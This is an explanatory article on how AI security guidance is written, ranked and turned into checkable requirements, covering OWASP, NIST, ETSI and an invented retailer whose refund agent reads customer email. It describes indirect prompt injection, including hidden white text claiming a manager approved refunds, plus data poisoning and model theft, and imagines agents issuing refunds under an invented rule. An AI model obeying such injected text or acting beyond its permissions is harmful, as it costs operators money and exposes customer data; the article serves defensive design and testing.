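# Turning security expertise into shared guidance, templates and standards for AI

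## What AI security guidance is and why organisations share it

AI security guidance is written advice, and sometimes rules, on protecting AI systems, their data and anything they can access from attack and misuse. Government agencies, standards bodies and volunteer communities publish it. Some of it is little more than a glossary of attacks, and some consists of numbered requirements that an auditor can check a company against. As has long been the practice in computer security, a small number of experts write down what they know, and organisations without such experts work from the text.

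Much of AI security is ordinary computer security, since an AI system runs on servers and sits behind passwords like any other software. The new problems come from the models. Developers train a large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots, on large amounts of text instead of programming its behaviour line by line, so nobody can find a fault by reading through the code. Companies also deploy agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as sending email or changing records. If an attacker fools an agent, it may send money rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

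### What can go wrong

The example here is an invented retailer with 200 staff. Its agent reads 1,000 customer emails a day, looks up orders and issues refunds, so it has access to the mailbox, the order database and the payment system. The retailer rents the model from a provider, and its own staff wrote the agent's instructions and connected the agent to the company's systems.

The threat most specific to such a system is prompt injection, in which text or other input makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker can type the instructions into a chat window or, in indirect prompt injection, place them in material that the system reads while working. For example, someone could email the retailer about a late parcel and add, in white text on a white background, that a manager has approved full refunds on the customer's last six orders. The model receives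 the retailer's instructions and the email as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which parts have authority.

Years ago, programmers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form, and solved it by writing code that keeps commands and data apart. Prompt injection has no such fix and, according to the security vendor Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, requires continuing risk management rather than a patch. Volume adds to the risk, since the retailer's agent would meet a hidden instruction every ten days even if only one email in 10,000 carried one.

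Leaked data is a more familiar harm. An agent that can look up any order can also disclose it, including the name and address. In SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), Rob T. Lee, the training company's chief AI officer, cites a chat app from the firm Codeway that exposed 300 million private messages from 25 million users. Attackers can also use a subtler method called model inversion, in which they work out sensitive facts about the training data by studying a model's outputs.

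In data poisoning, an attacker slips malicious examples into the data from which a model learns. Developers will probably discover this only after training, if at all, according to *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies. The retailer did not train its model, but if it later trained the model further on old customer emails, anyone who had written to it could have planted malicious examples in the training data. Ready-made components carry a related risk, because a downloaded model, or the software that connects the agent to the payment system, may contain a stranger's changes.

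Thieves can steal a model by copying its weights (the numbers that training produces) or by sending it enough questions to build an imitation. This is mainly the provider's problem, but it matters somewhat to customers such as the retailer, because a thief with a private copy can practise attacks on it unobserved.

Excessive permission makes most of the other threats more damaging. If an agent can refund any sum to any bank account, an attacker can steal whatever amount they ask for with one successful injection. The same attack achieves much less if the agent can refund only the price of the order, and only to the card that paid. Even without an attacker, an agent with broad access can do damage by making a mistake.

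### Kinds of document

People use "guidance" and "standard" loosely for at least eight kinds of document, which run roughly from loose to strict.

A taxonomy sorts attacks into classes and sets the terms used to describe them. The best-known one for AI comes from NIST, the US agency for measurement and technical standards. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacks and the measures against them. A draft of the next edition (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy is meant to give other standards and guides a common language. Without one, a buyer and a supplier might mean different things by "poisoning" and be unable to agree on who should prevent it.

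A ranked list of risks shows a busy team where to begin. OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose projects anyone may join, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the top three risks in the 2026 ranking are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. OWASP (2025) has a separate list for agents.

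A code of practice, usually issued by a government, sets out the conduct expected of an industry before the government is ready to require it. The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) is an example. A control catalogue is a numbered list of controls for organisations to select from. A control is a measure, such as a spending cap or an approval step, that prevents, limits or detects a harm, and NIST's SP 800-53 contains hundreds of them. Few organisations can select controls well for an unfamiliar technology, so an overlay provides a ready-made selection adapted to one kind of system. NIST began a series of overlays for AI in 2025. A checklist or template reduces the work further, to answering questions or filling in blanks. OWASP's LLM AI Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist (2024) does this for managers who are about to adopt a language model.

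A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has approved under rules on consensus and voting. In ETSI's baseline standard, for example, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Certification schemes are the strictest form, in which an outside party confirms that an organisation meets a set of requirements. A widely known example is Britain's Cyber Essentials, which covers five areas of basic security and is not specific to AI. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the British technology ministry DSIT, reports that 5% of all businesses and 35% of large businesses hold the certification.

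The table shows what each kind might offer the retailer against one danger, an email that tricks the agent into issuing a false refund. The wording is illustrative.

| Kind of document | What it might contain about the false refund |
|---|---|
| Taxonomy | A definition of indirect prompt injection and its place among other attacks |
| Ranked risk list | Prompt injection in first place, with a sample attack and some remedies |
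| Code of practice | A principle: design the system so that a manipulated input does little harm |
| Control catalogue | A general control on least privilege: give each account only the access its work needs |
| Overlay | The same control, reworded for agents and the tools they call |
| Checklist or template | A question: what is the largest refund the agent can issue without a person's approval? |
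| Formal standard | A requirement: the operator shall grant the agent only the permissions its function needs |
| Certification scheme | An assessor's check of those permissions, and a certificate if they pass |

Knowledge tends to move down this table over time. The British code became an ETSI technical specification in April 2025 and a European Standard that December. According to its own editors, OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free 383-page online guide, shaped the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. The editors have an interest in saying so, but ETSI cites the Exchange under ten of the thirteen principles in its baseline standard, which supports the general point.

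### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

All of these documents start out voluntary. NIST describes its taxonomy as "voluntary guidelines", and even a "shall" in a formal standard binds only organisations that have agreed to follow the standard, though they often have little choice about agreeing.

Organisations most commonly become bound by security guidance through contracts. The retailer will know this from card payments, where banks and card networks require merchants by contract to follow PCI DSS, an industry security standard. In the British survey, 26% of large businesses required their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, up from 10% a year earlier. One small firm told DSIT's interviewers that it was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it", and a charity reported that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without one. Under ETSI's standard, an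 organisation that uses an outside provider should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. A company can therefore be bound by a standard that another organisation chose, two or three contracts away.

Laws give standards different degrees of force. US law requires federal agencies to apply controls from SP 800-53, but a private retailer can choose whether to use them. The EU takes a softer approach, in which a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching law. A European standard becomes a harmonised standard only when the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Companies may still prove compliance by other means, but they must then make the whole argument themselves.

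### The shortage of people who know

The first reason to share AI security guidance is that expertise is scarce, as recent surveys suggest, though only indirectly. ISC2 (2025), a membership body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 16,029 of them. AI was the skill they most often named as a need, at 41%, ahead of cloud security at 36%. The AI figure covers all AI skills, including the use of AI for defence. SANS Institute surveyed 947 security leaders and recruiters about AI security specifically and found that 38% of organisations give staff comprehensive training in it and 21% have a comprehensive framework for it. Both bodies sell training or certificates, so they have a reason to find a shortage.

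Security leaders told the consultancy PwC that they felt least prepared for threats to AI systems (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*). In a survey by the professional association ISACA, 71% of organisations had never rehearsed their response to an AI incident, and 3% had mature written procedures for one (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*).

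The British government's figures are probably the most useful, since they come from a representative sample and from a body with nothing to sell. Of the businesses that were using AI, adopting it or considering it, 24% had security practices for it, another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans. Among medium-sized businesses like the retailer, 39% had already adopted AI tools. None of these surveys counts the people who can attack an AI system and explain how they did it, and a retailer with 200 staff is unlikely to employ one.

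### The arithmetic of sharing

Sharing guidance saves expert time overall only if enough organisations use it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an organisation needs 30 expert-days to write its own guidance but only 5 to adapt a shared text. Producing the shared text takes 600 expert-days, because its writers must cover many kinds of system and settle their disagreements. Each organisation that adapts it saves 25 days, so the two approaches break even at 600 / 25 = 24 organisations, when each takes 720 expert-days in total. With 10 organisations, sharing takes 650 days, compared with 300 for writing separately. With 200, it takes 1,600 days, compared with 6,000.

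The break-even number is the time it takes to produce the shared text divided by the time it saves each user, and it is quite sensitive to the time saved. If the text is so general that adapting it takes 20 days, the saving falls to 10 days and the break-even number rises to 60 organisations. If adapting it takes as long as writing from scratch, the shared text never breaks even, however many organisations use it.

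Real projects seem to break even easily. Hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, which drew more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, according to OWASP (2026). If 300 contributors had given ten days each (again, invented figures), the list would have taken 3,000 expert-days. It would break even if 120 users saved 25 days each, which is about one user for every 83 of those early downloads. However, not everyone who downloads guidance uses it. Among British businesses that knew of some government guidance on cyber security, 38% reported changing anything as a result.

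The calculation leaves out one benefit of sharing and one risk. Many organisations have nobody who can spend the 30 days writing their own guidance, so without a shared text they would have none. But a mistake in a shared text reaches every organisation that adopts it, not only the one that wrote it.

The five days of adaptation can never be cut to zero, because the people who write a shared text have not seen the retailer's order database, do not know what the agent's account can do in the payment system, and cannot decide how much refund fraud the owners will tolerate. They might sensibly recommend that a person approve everything an agent does. At two minutes an email, that would take the retailer about 33 hours of work a day, or four full-time staff, whose wages may well exceed the losses they prevent. A bank might readily accept that cost. ETSI leaves this judgement to the operator,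 who must choose controls based on their cost and the company's tolerance for risk. Smaller firms in the British survey sometimes found that official guidance was written for larger businesses and systems, and asked for simple step-by-step guides.

How much organisations save by sharing guidance depends on its openness, speed and rigour. Openness covers who may help write the text and who can read it. A free document can reach more users than one behind a paywall, so the cost of producing it can be spread more widely. Speed is the time between the need arising and a usable text appearing. Organisations that deploy an agent in the meantime must write their own guidance or go without. Rigour depends on how well experts have reviewed the content, what evidence supports it, and whether anyone can test that an organisation has followed it. Vague guidance is easier to write, but the people adapting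 it have to work out the details themselves.

There are trade-offs between these qualities. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released its new draft taxonomy, which includes an index of attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The 39-day comment period lets outsiders correct the text but delays the final version that others can build on. Delays also add up when one document relies on another. ETSI's standard, adopted in December 2025, still refers to the 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy, although NIST had finished a newer one earlier in 2025.

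## Collecting expert knowledge and ranking the risks

People who write security guidance first have to find out what experts know and decide which dangers matter most. In AI security, they draw mainly on research papers, accounts of attacks on real systems, incident databases, and practitioners' votes. These sources can differ considerably in how they present the same danger, so the choice of sources affects which dangers rank highest.

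### Four sources of knowledge

NIST compiled its taxonomy by reviewing the research literature. The 2025 edition has six authors, from NIST, a university, a security company, and the American and British governments' AI institutes. A literature review can identify an attack long before criminals try it. Academics showed how to poison training data years before most companies had a model that attackers would want to target. Researchers also tend to state what an attacker must know and control, which helps readers judge whether an attack could work against their own system.

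The literature has much less information about how often attacks happen. Researchers get credit for new and clever attacks, and they could not publish a paper showing that an agent allowed to refund any amount will sometimes refund the wrong amount. The taxonomy describes attacks but does not rank them.

ATLAS, a free knowledge base from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, collects techniques that people have used against working AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, an older knowledge base about ordinary hacking. ATLAS separates the attacker's goal at each stage from the technique used to achieve it, and illustrates the techniques with case studies. These come from real crimes and from exercises in which security staff attacked a system with permission. In one crime, two people in China fooled a tax office's face recognition with a hijacked camera feed and collected $77 million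 through fake invoices.

Described in this way, the false refund at the retailer would start with the attacker learning that an agent reads the company's mail, followed by the hidden instruction and then the agent's call to the payment system. From such an account, a defender can see several places to stop the attack. But a single case study is enough to document a technique, so ATLAS cannot show how often the technique is used. It also depends on victims and researchers volunteering what they know, and it has no natural place for accidents because it catalogues what attackers do.

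Incidents in a database can be counted, and the counts can surprise experts who have been worrying about other risks. However, an incident gets into a database only if someone notices it, recognises it as an AI problem and reports it. If the retailer's bookkeeper found the false refund, she would probably record it as ordinary fraud, and it would never reach a public database.

Voters can draw on this unreported experience, including attacks that their employers keep confidential. A project can also hold a vote before any data exist. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's project on language models, told ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, that the risks on its first list three years ago were purely theoretical. But voters can share a mistaken belief. Wilson said that practitioners at the time wrongly thought prompt injection was comparable to SQL injection and that enough care could largely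 prevent it. People in one profession read the same articles and go to the same conferences, so 300 votes may represent far fewer than 300 independent opinions.

### How OWASP made its 2026 list

Earlier editions of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications relied on practitioners' judgement. For OWASP (2026), released in August, the project checked that judgement against recorded incidents. The team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, the team then built classifiers, programs that read and sorted the records, which identified 6,639 incidents with enough detail to use.

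The team gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The project's leaders explained that the list is a consensus product, and that they did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They still wanted the incident data to be able to change an entry's rank when it differed widely from the vote.

The table gives the old and new ranks, with the moves worked out by subtraction.

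| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 | 2026 | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | 1 | 1 | none |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data | 2 | 2 | none |
| Excessive agency | The system has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs | 6 | 3 | up 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or program from outside is unsafe | 3 | 4 | down 1 |
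| Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts what the model learns | 4 | 5 | down 1 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests use up computing power or money without limit | 10 | 6 | up 4 |
| Misinformation | A false but believable output leads a person or program to act wrongly | 9 | 7 | up 2 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Outsiders extract instructions and other material meant only for the model | 7 | 8 | down 1 |
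| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the store of documents that the model searches | 8 | 9 | down 1 |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 | down 5 |

Press accounts differ on how the rankings changed. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Invicti that quotes the document at length, calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list, but unbounded consumption rose one place further. ReversingLabs lists misinformation sixth and unbounded consumption seventh, while Invicti and SC Media give the reverse order.

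Unbounded consumption rose the most, apparently with little influence from the new data. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by another vendor, Mend.io, attributes the rise to the practitioners' votes. The worry is that an attacker can run up a large bill for the victim while spending almost nothing. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, as the agent calls the model again, queries other services and retries failed steps.

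Ranks also don't show whether a risk has grown or shrunk. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created an OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that improper output handling "dropped because everything above it got more urgent". He may be right, but it would also have dropped if developers had become better at checking outputs. Readers would need both years' underlying scores to distinguish these explanations.

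Excessive agency ranked high by both votes and incidents. Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP, considers this the clearest agreement between the two on the list, although Invicti at one point says the same of sensitive information disclosure. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high rank. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own faults, so restricting it could make it less secure. This is mostly an objection to restriction as a remedy, since permissions that help an agent fix things can still make an attack on it worse.

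### How much the weights matter

The weights OWASP chooses can determine which risk ranks first. In the example below, three risks each have two invented scores out of 10, one from voters and one based on the incident record. The last two columns are weighted averages of those scores.

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | 75% vote, 25% incidents | 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 2 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
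| Excessive agency | 7 | 8 | 7.25 | 7.5 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 9 | 3.75 | 5.5 |

For prompt injection, the first average is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.0. It ranks first when the vote has three-quarters of the weight, but falls behind excessive agency when the weights are equal. If *w* is the weight of the vote, the two risks have the same score when 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 7*w* + 8(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 2/3. In this example, prompt injection ranks first only if the vote has more than two-thirds of the weight.

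Under the 75/25 rule, the incident record can contribute at most 2.5 points out of 10. A risk with full marks from the voters scores at least 7.5, even with no recorded incidents. Misinformation, which the voters scored 2 out of 10, cannot score above 4.0, even with a 10 from the incident record. A project that chooses these weights decides in advance that incident data may adjust the experts' ranking but will rarely overturn it.

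That is a reasonable choice for the first year of a new dataset, since the data may have flaws that nobody has discovered yet. But it also means the experts could hardly have failed, so Wilson's description of the process as "testing" their judgement against incidents is a little generous. The people who chose the weights also have some stake in the results. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, advises readers to keep both of his roles in mind. Readers could judge the weights more easily if lists of this kind showed the rankings by votes and by incidents side by side.

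### Why prompt injection stayed first

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

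This could be true. Few people die of diseases that nearly everyone is vaccinated against, and it would be a mistake to stop vaccinating because so few die. But a low count fits other explanations equally well. Suppose 100 injection attacks succeed in a year. Attackers may have made 100,000 attempts, of which defences stopped 99,900, or 200 attempts, of which defences stopped 100. The public record would look the same in both cases.

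To separate these cases, someone would have to count attempts as well as successes. Companies could pool their logs of blocked injections, or researchers could set up decoy agents and record how often strangers try to manipulate them. Researchers could also compare companies that run similar agents but differ in the strength of their defences. If defences have a large effect, the weakly defended companies should suffer far more successful injections per agent. Another option is to switch off the defences in a test system and replay real attacks against it to measure how much the defences contribute.

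The rest of OWASP's list gives some reason to doubt that defence alone explains the low count for injection. Defence should also have lowered the count for leaks of sensitive information, which companies have worked hard to prevent for much longer, yet leaks appear in the incident record about as often as practitioners expect. Wilson also says that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are improving at detecting them, which seems inconsistent with detection keeping the count low. Defences could still explain the low count if they work at a later stage, so that an attacker fools the model but the model lacks the permissions to do any harm. Most injections would then fool the model without causing an incident to report.

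Reporting bias is another possible explanation, probably a strong one. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products that many customers use, so that all of them can install a fix. The retailer's staff wrote their agent's instructions themselves, so if someone manipulates the agent, other customers have no product to update. The company would also have little reason to publicise the loss. New reporting laws may not help much. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours, but as Constantin notes, the law covers products and not how a company deploys an agent.

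OWASP's classifiers may also have put injections under other headings. The false refund could be labeled an injection, based on how the attacker got in, or excessive agency, based on why the attack cost so much money. If the same email had extracted a customer's address, a reader might well have filed it under disclosure of sensitive information. Reports usually describe effects, because victims see those first, so a system that gives each incident a single label will tend to undercount causes.

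Small error rates would matter. The 6,639 incidents average 664 for each of the ten categories, so if the classifiers mislabelled 5% of them, that would be 332 incidents, or half an average category. The 1,075 records that lacked detail might also have contained a higher proportion of injections than the rest, since a short report may well leave out the injected text. OWASP could settle much of this by labelling a random sample by hand, allowing several labels for each incident, and publishing the classifiers' error rate for each category.

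Another possibility is that criminals use injection less than practitioners fear. Ordinary phishing and stolen passwords still work, so criminals have no need to learn a new method. Practitioners have also ranked injection first three times in a row, and some may now vote for it partly out of habit.

The defence effect is therefore plausible but unproven, and it probably explains only part of the gap. A better argument for keeping injection first is that countermeasures make it less likely but never rule it out, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs. Injection also gives an attacker a way to cause many of the other harms on the list. A rare event can deserve first place if it is hard to prevent and very harmful when it happens, but a count of incidents does not measure that severity.

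### Why misinformation ranked higher in the record than in the vote

Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, although it was near the top in the incident data. Invicti calls this the widest gap between the two rankings. OWASP's category covers any incorrect or unsupported output credible enough to influence a person, program or agent, even when there is no attacker. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whose claim was based on its chatbot's incorrect description of the airline's fare rules.

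Invicti thinks the voters' views are out of date. When most language models were chatbots, a wrong answer did little harm unless someone believed it, but an agent may act on its own wrong answer. Invicti imagines a programming assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. A retailer's agent might invent a rule that customers can return goods after a year, and then issue refunds under it.

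Mend.io suggests instead that security staff are trained to think about attackers, and so overlook failures that don't involve one. If voters just lack experience with agents, the gap should shrink over the next few editions as more of them gain it, but it should persist if they consider errors to be someone else's job. That view would be reasonable, since many people define security as protection against attack and misuse, and would leave a model's accidental errors to the team responsible for quality.

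Reporting bias may also make misinformation look more common in the record than it is, and injection rarer. A chatbot's absurd answer is easy to notice, makes a good news story and embarrasses nobody who reports it, so it is more likely than a quiet theft to reach a database of AI harms. Mend.io says that the most expensive failures in the record have no attacker, but the published method is based on how often incidents happened, and a hundred absurd answers may cost less than one stolen customer database.

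OWASP attributes the gap between the record and the vote to a fault in the record for injection, and to a fault in the vote for misinformation. Both explanations may be correct, but each needs its own evidence. Otherwise a project can always find a reason to trust whichever source supports the ranking it expected. Misinformation rose only two places, and a company whose agents act on their own answers may want to rank it higher.

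### Making a separate list for agents

OWASP's language-model list treats the model as a component inside an application. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models that act by using tools and carrying memory between sessions. The retailer needs both lists because its agent reads text like any other language model and also moves money.

The project could not count incidents in the same way for a technology few companies had yet deployed. OWASP (2025) instead describes more than a year of research, review and refinement, with contributions from over 100 people, including security researchers. The contributors also drew on published material, and an expert review board examined the work. The list includes dangers that a list about single models would easily miss, such as one agent's error spreading through a chain of other agents.

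A review board can catch mistakes that a large group of contributors would let through, and it can reject a popular entry that makes no technical sense. But it cannot provide the missing data, and if its members come from the same circles as the contributors, they will share many of the same assumptions. The agentic list is probably best read as an informed forecast. The 2026 language-model list shows how OWASP might check such a forecast once enough incidents have accumulated.

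The list took a year to produce, so a company that deployed an agent in early 2025 had to manage without it until December, when it may already have made its main design decisions. A small team could have written a list in a month, but it would have been less likely to notice what it had left out.

### How writers choose what to include

In *Who Comes Up with this Stuff?*, Neil, Sri Ramulu and colleagues (2023) asked 21 people how they write general security advice for employees, students and customers with no special knowledge of security. Twelve of the writers were freelancers, six worked in university security departments and three worked in industry. The researchers interviewed each writer for 30 to 60 minutes between September 2021 and March 2022, then labelled the transcripts by topic and identified 17 themes. A second researcher independently labelled five of the transcripts, and the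 two researchers' labels agreed well.

The writers usually gathered information, drafted the advice with colleagues from other departments, sent it to senior staff for review and then published it. Twenty of the 21 writers used material from outside sources. Ten used ISO standards, nine used NIST publications and eight used PCI DSS, the payment card standard. Together they named 20 sources, but only five had six or more users. Neil and colleagues point out that if a standard has a badly chosen scope or suits only technical readers, advice based on it can have the same problem. Mistakes in documents such as the OWASP list or the NIST taxonomy could spread in the same way to people who have never seen the original.

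Thirteen of the writers said incidents or current trends determined their priorities, and 16 said they updated their advice after such events became prominent. Most had little to say about what they gave less priority. Four mentioned dropping advice about obsolete technology, and a few others mentioned advice that was impractical or too technical. The writers' advice kept growing because they added topics in response to events and seldom removed any.

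The interviews gave little support to the researchers' suspicion that lawyers were partly to blame. The researchers had reasoned that a company might cover every conceivable danger to limit its liability. A third of the writers said their legal department was involved, a third said it sometimes was, and the rest either said it was not or did not know. A simpler explanation is that experts find nearly everything important. Neil and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts who were asked for the five most important things people should do to stay safe online named 118 different things between them. In the same body of research, experts judged 89% of 374 pieces of advice useful.

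The study is limited as evidence about AI guidance because it is small, relies on the writers' self-reports, and took place before companies had widely deployed agents. Its participants also wrote for the general public, whereas OWASP writes for developers and security staff. But OWASP's contributors probably face much the same temptation to keep adding material, and new AI security incidents occur quickly.

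Limiting a list to ten entries is a partial remedy, because a new entry has to replace an old one. In 2026, however, OWASP kept all ten categories from the 2025 edition, renaming one, and widened existing categories to cover new dangers. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and poisoning includes attacks on the later training that adapts a model to a particular use. Improper output handling also grew in scope, even though it fell to last place. A developer who works through the list therefore has more to do than a year earlier.

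Neil and colleagues recommend that writers review their advice on a schedule instead of waiting for the next incident, agree on which topics to cover permanently, and talk to their readers early, which the participants rarely did. Bradley Reaves, who co-wrote the study, said in a statement from his university, NC State, that employers should not blame an employee for breaking "one of a thousand security rules". For the retailer, talking to readers early would mean asking the staff who handle refunds which checks they could carry out on a busy day.

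## Turning a risk into a requirement that can be checked

OWASP ranks prompt injection first, but the retailer's programmers can't implement a ranking. Someone has to turn the risk into a requirement that a programmer can implement and an assessor can check. Much official guidance isn't that specific. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project*, described guidelines for AI as often very high-level and saw a need for ones that assessors could apply consistently.

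### From a threat to a requirement

The retailer might first write the requirement as "prevent prompt injection". Nobody could comply with that, because no known method stops every injection. Testing couldn't confirm compliance either, since an agent that resists a thousand attacks may fail on the next one. Writing a better requirement takes six steps.

The writer first describes the threat as ATLAS does, as a chain of events, here running from the hidden text in the email to the payment. This description shows where the retailer could step in and gives later readers the reason for the rule. RAND, an American research organisation, provides such reasons in a table that lists each AI security control with the threats it reduces and why it is relevant.

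The next step is to set the control objective, which is the result the control should achieve. A realistic objective is "Hidden text never costs the retailer more than a small sum", because the retailer decides how much its payment system will pay out. Ideally, the model would never obey hidden text, but the retailer has no way to ensure that. It therefore accepts that some injections will succeed, in exchange for a limit on the loss.

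The writer then names who is responsible for meeting the requirement. The provider can't see the retailer's refunds, and the staff who answer customers can't change the payment system, so the retailer's developers are responsible. If the requirement named nobody, each group could assume that another would meet it.

The fourth step is to choose between "shall" and "should". An organisation may depart from a "should" if it has a good reason, so "should" suits measures that some organisations can't afford or don't need. The retailer wants no exceptions when money leaves the company, so it uses "shall". ETSI bans "must" from its standards except in direct quotations, so readers don't have to wonder whether "must" is stronger than "shall".

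The requirement also needs a measurable condition. A programmer would have to guess what "large refunds" means, so the retailer has to pick a figure. Suppose its agent issues 100 refunds a day, ten of them above £50. At two minutes each, employees would spend 20 minutes a day approving those ten, compared with 33 hours for checking every email. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, similarly advises companies to sort an agent's actions by their impact and by how easily someone can reverse them. Some actions then need approval, some only a notification, and the agent takes the rest alone.

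Where the check happens matters as much as the £50 limit. If the retailer only instructed the model to seek approval above £50, the rule would reach the model as text, like the attacker's email, and the attacker could try to get the model to ignore it. OpenAI advises companies that deploy agents not to let untrusted content authorise consequential actions by itself. The retailer therefore puts the check in the payment system, which does not process the emails. Its requirement is now "refunds above £50 shall need a named employee's approval, enforced outside the model".

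Last, the writer decides what evidence will show compliance. Here it would be the code that makes the check, the results of testing it, and a payment log with the approver's name beside each refund above £50. If the writer can't think of any record or test that would reveal a breach, the wording is probably still too vague.

### Testing the refund rule

A tester can leave out the model and send requests to the payment system from the agent's account, as if an attacker had complete control of the model, then compare the results with the table below.

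| Request from the agent's account | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Refund £50.00 without approval | Paid |
| Refund £50.01 without approval | Held |
| Refund £50.01, with a note that "a manager has approved this" | Held |
| Refund £50.01 after a named employee approves it | Paid, with the employee's name in the log |
| Refund £80 after an employee approves £60 | Held |
| Use the same approval for a second refund | Held |
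| Raise the £50 limit | Refused |

Ordinary code makes this decision, so the same request always gets the same answer, and a single test at £50.01 is enough to show how the code handles that amount. Another programmer can also read the few lines involved. The tester could still miss a different route to the money, such as vouchers or a second account, so she should first list everything of value that the agent can give away.

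Writing out the tests also reveals a gap in the requirement. An attacker who asks for six refunds of £49 receives £294 without anyone's approval. The retailer could close the gap by applying the limit to each customer's total over 30 days. An attacker with 100 customer accounts could still take £5,000, so the retailer would probably also want a limit on total refunds per day.

Measuring how often hidden text fools the model is much harder. A model may respond differently to the same email on different occasions, and a small change in wording can change the result, so the tester has to run many trials and estimate a rate. Suppose she sends 100 injections and the model resists them all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. The tester can therefore rule out only failure rates above about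 3%, with 95% confidence.

A 3% rate is high enough to matter. If the retailer receives one hidden instruction every ten days, as in the earlier example, around one of the 36 or so it receives each year would succeed. An attacker who sent 100 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. If the model resists every attack in a test, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and below 0.01% about 30,000.

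Even 30,000 clean trials could mislead. A tester learns much less from 100 rewordings of one trick than from 100 different tricks, and real attackers keep looking for wording that she did not try. The result also applies only to the version of the model she tested, which the provider may replace. The retailer should still run such tests, because a model that resists most injections leaves fewer for the payment system to catch, but it should not rely on them to limit its losses.

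### What ETSI's baseline standard requires

ETSI's standard has 13 principles, arranged by phases of a system's life: four for design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for the end of life, when an organisation disposes of models and data. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 use "shall" and 23 use only "should".

The mix of "shall" and "should" varies between topics. All six provisions on the supply chain contain "shall", but only four of the 15 on human responsibility, testing and monitoring do. For instance, an operator "shall" log what the system and its users do but only "should" analyse the logs, so a company could comply without anyone reading them. ETSI may have had practical reasons for the weaker wording. With a rented model, for example, the retailer couldn't follow ETSI's recommendation to monitor a system's internal states.

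ETSI divides most duties among developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who deploy and maintain it; and data custodians, who control the access to and integrity of its data. The retailer is all three, because its staff built the agent around a rented model, run it, and control the order database. The provider is also a developer, so when a provision begins "Developers shall", the two companies have to work out which of them it applies to. A developer that can't resolve a threat has to tell operators, who have to tell end-users. The provider would warn the retailer that the model remains open to prompt injection, and the retailer would pass the warning on to the employees and customers who use the agent.

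Some of ETSI's wording is careless. ETSI recommends helping "affected entities" after an incident, but defines them as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems", presumably meaning indirectly affected. It also says end-users "shall" protect sensitive data, although a customer who writes about a late parcel has never agreed to the standard. Such mistakes matter more in a standard than in an article because companies may copy a standard's wording into contracts.

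Some provisions are much easier for an assessor to test than others. One of the hardest to test requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI does not specify which attacks, how much effort the attacker makes, or how much damage a system may suffer and still count as withstanding them. Depending on how strictly an assessor reads the provision, either no language model would pass or nearly all would. ETSI acknowledges in another provision that AI systems carry a higher risk even after an organisation has applied controls.

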